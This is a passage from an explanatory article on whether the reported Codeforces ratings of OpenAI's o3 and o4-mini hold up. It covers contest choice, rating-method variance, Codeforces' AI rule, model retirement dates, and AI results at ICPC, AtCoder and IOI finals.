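The choice of contests could matter nearly as much as the terminal. Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini's rating fell over recent contests from a peak above 2300 to around 1900. Testing on contests near the peak could account for almost 200 points of the gap with OpenAI's rating. A rating from a single contest of eight problems has a standard error of perhaps 250 points, but o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined too, so bad luck for one model is not enough to explain the drop. Zheng and colleagues suggest that problem setters had begun to choose tasks that models fail at, to make cheating less useful, or that the style of contests had changed.

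Older contests carry the opposite risk, that a model has already seen the answers. The benchmark lists o4-mini's training data as ending on 31 May 2024. The contests in OpenAI's February evaluation ran from December 2023 to August 2024. If OpenAI reused them for o4-mini, some would have taken place before that cutoff.

Differences in contest selection and rating method do not help explain the gap. OpenAI's February test used only Division 1 and combined contests, but o4-mini did worse on those in LiveCodeBench Pro, with ratings of 2040 and 1840. For the early o3 checkpoint, a rough calculation from problem ratings, similar to the benchmark's, gave a rating about 100 points higher than OpenAI's method did.

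### How far settings can move a rating

A second group, mostly at Huawei, studied how such ratings are measured. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from two ratings that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for the same version of its R1 model, first 2029 and later 1530. LiveCodeBench Pro put R1 at 1442, 587 points below DeepSeek's first figure. That drop is almost as large as o4-mini's, and R1 was not built around tools, so a gap of this size can arise without a terminal.

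The group tested o4-mini and four Chinese models on 260 problems from 37 Codeforces contests held from February to September 2025. They compared each model's results with those of the people who had entered, and looked for the rating at which a contestant would be expected to finish in the same place as the model. This method is closer to OpenAI's than LiveCodeBench Pro's is.

The group's first experiment varied only the order of submissions. A model wrote three, six or nine programs for a problem, and the group scored the set twice, once with a correct program submitted first and once with all the failures first. The second order gives a lower place because failed submissions are penalized. The difference reached 320 points in one contest for o4-mini and 394 for the Qwen3 model.

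Those are the extremes; for DeepSeek v3.1, the average difference was 17 points with three programs and 70 with nine. An estimate that pools a dozen contests, as OpenAI did for its February rating, would move by about the average, so the 320 is not an error bar on 2719. The result also shows that sample ranking helps a model avoid penalties as well as find solutions, because it moves a correct program up the queue.

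The choice of division had a bigger effect. DeepSeek v3.1 was rated 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1,122 points. This is surprising because Division 4 contests are the easiest. LiveCodeBench Pro found the reverse, with its models averaging 1422 in Division 4 and 1146 in Division 2. DeepSeek's low Division 4 rating may be due to ratings being based on places. Thousands of people solve nearly everything in an easy contest, so missing a single problem can drop a model thousands of places. But Zheng, Dong and colleagues used only two contests from each division, few enough that one bad contest can produce a large difference.

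Repeating the same test also changed the results. Over eight contests, MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 in one run and 1,483 in another, while Kimi K2's average varied by no more than 29 points across three runs. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its ratings for the two runs differed by 1,348 points.

The study could not use Codeforces' full hidden tests, which are not public. Instead, the group had a language model write most of the 13,691 test inputs and took the correct outputs from official solutions. For problems that accept several answers, another model wrote the program that checks them. The group acknowledges that a flawed solution could pass these tests, and a faulty checker could presumably reject a correct one. The study lists only three Division 1 contests, the kind that matters most for a claim about 2700-rated ability.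 Its figures are a good reason to ask OpenAI for its settings, but they are not enough to determine whether 2719 is too high.

### Why nobody could simply enter the models in a contest

Codeforces users wanted a more direct test as soon as they heard about the o3 preview. In December 2024, a user called di_z pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew which problems the model had solved, and proposed that it compete in live rounds. An OpenAI engineer would paste in the problem statements, let the model test its code on the sample inputs, submit whatever code it returned, and publish a screen recording afterwards. di_z also asked Codeforces to create special accounts for AI systems and exclude them when calculating people's ratings.

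The site's ban on AI tools, then three months old, prevented researchers from entering a model in a round without special permission. Mirzayanov's *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024) prohibits contestants from giving a model all or part of a problem to get a solution. The rule covers both registered contestants and people who take part out of competition, which is the usual way to attempt a round without affecting the ratings. Anyone may use AI freely outside contests, so researchers could still submit a model's programs after a round ended.

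An OpenAI spokesperson said in July 2025 that "models like o3 rank among the top 100 in coding/math contests", according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. The quote doesn't identify a contest, and the rank is higher than the top 200 that OpenAI's researchers claimed in February for the early checkpoint.

One team later ignored the rule. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's system, competing under ordinary-looking accounts, finished first in three live Codeforces rounds in March 2026, two of them in Division 2.

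### Can anyone still test o3 and o4-mini?

Outside testers have almost run out of time to check the ratings. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and o3 is no longer available there either. Developers kept access for longer. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini's shutdown for 23 October 2026 in its *Deprecations*, and by November the model was gone from the list of upcoming shutdowns. That list still includes o3, which OpenAI will shut down for developers on 11 December 2026. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model.

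Until then, an outsider could give o3 a terminal and run it on contests held after its release. The terminal would supply the missing tools, and using newer contests would avoid the risk of memorised solutions. Nearly everyone has already lost the chance to do this with o4-mini. Unlike gpt-oss, neither model can be downloaded, so only OpenAI will be able to repeat the April test after the shutdown.

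### Contests with the organisers in charge

OpenAI later entered contests in which others set the problems and judged the answers, but it used models newer than o3 and o4-mini. The first of the two most important contests was the ICPC World Finals, held in Baku on 4 September 2025, where teams had five hours to solve a set of algorithmic problems (Google DeepMind, 2025).

OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said that the company's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC, a collegiate programming contest, while the best human team solved 11 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system solved 11 problems on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. An official ICPC judge assessed OpenAI's programs alongside the students' entries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans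 and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems.

This leaves far less to guess about than an estimated rating does, because the problems were new, the time limit was fixed, and OpenAI stated how many submissions the system needed. The main missing detail is how much computing power the models used. No contest rule limited this for the models, though ICPC teams are limited to three people and one computer.

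The second contest was the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo in 2026. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* announces a "Human vs. AI" exhibition match against an OpenAI agent, with an extra 600,000 yen for any human who beat it and came first. The five problems were worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, 8,300 in all. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system scored all 8,300 and the best human 4,300. The system had no internet access. OpenAI sponsored the event. Two hours in, the system had failed several times on the two hardest problems, and it took about three hours to solve the first of them.

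Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the contest that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it to use more computing power. He said OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

OpenAI also won the other division, in which contestants look for the best possible answer to one open-ended problem. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's model had come second in that division a year earlier, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, and the company's models had not been good enough to compete in the algorithm division.

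Other developers have reached the same level. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models that attempted the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics problems during the contest, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best student scored 498.27.
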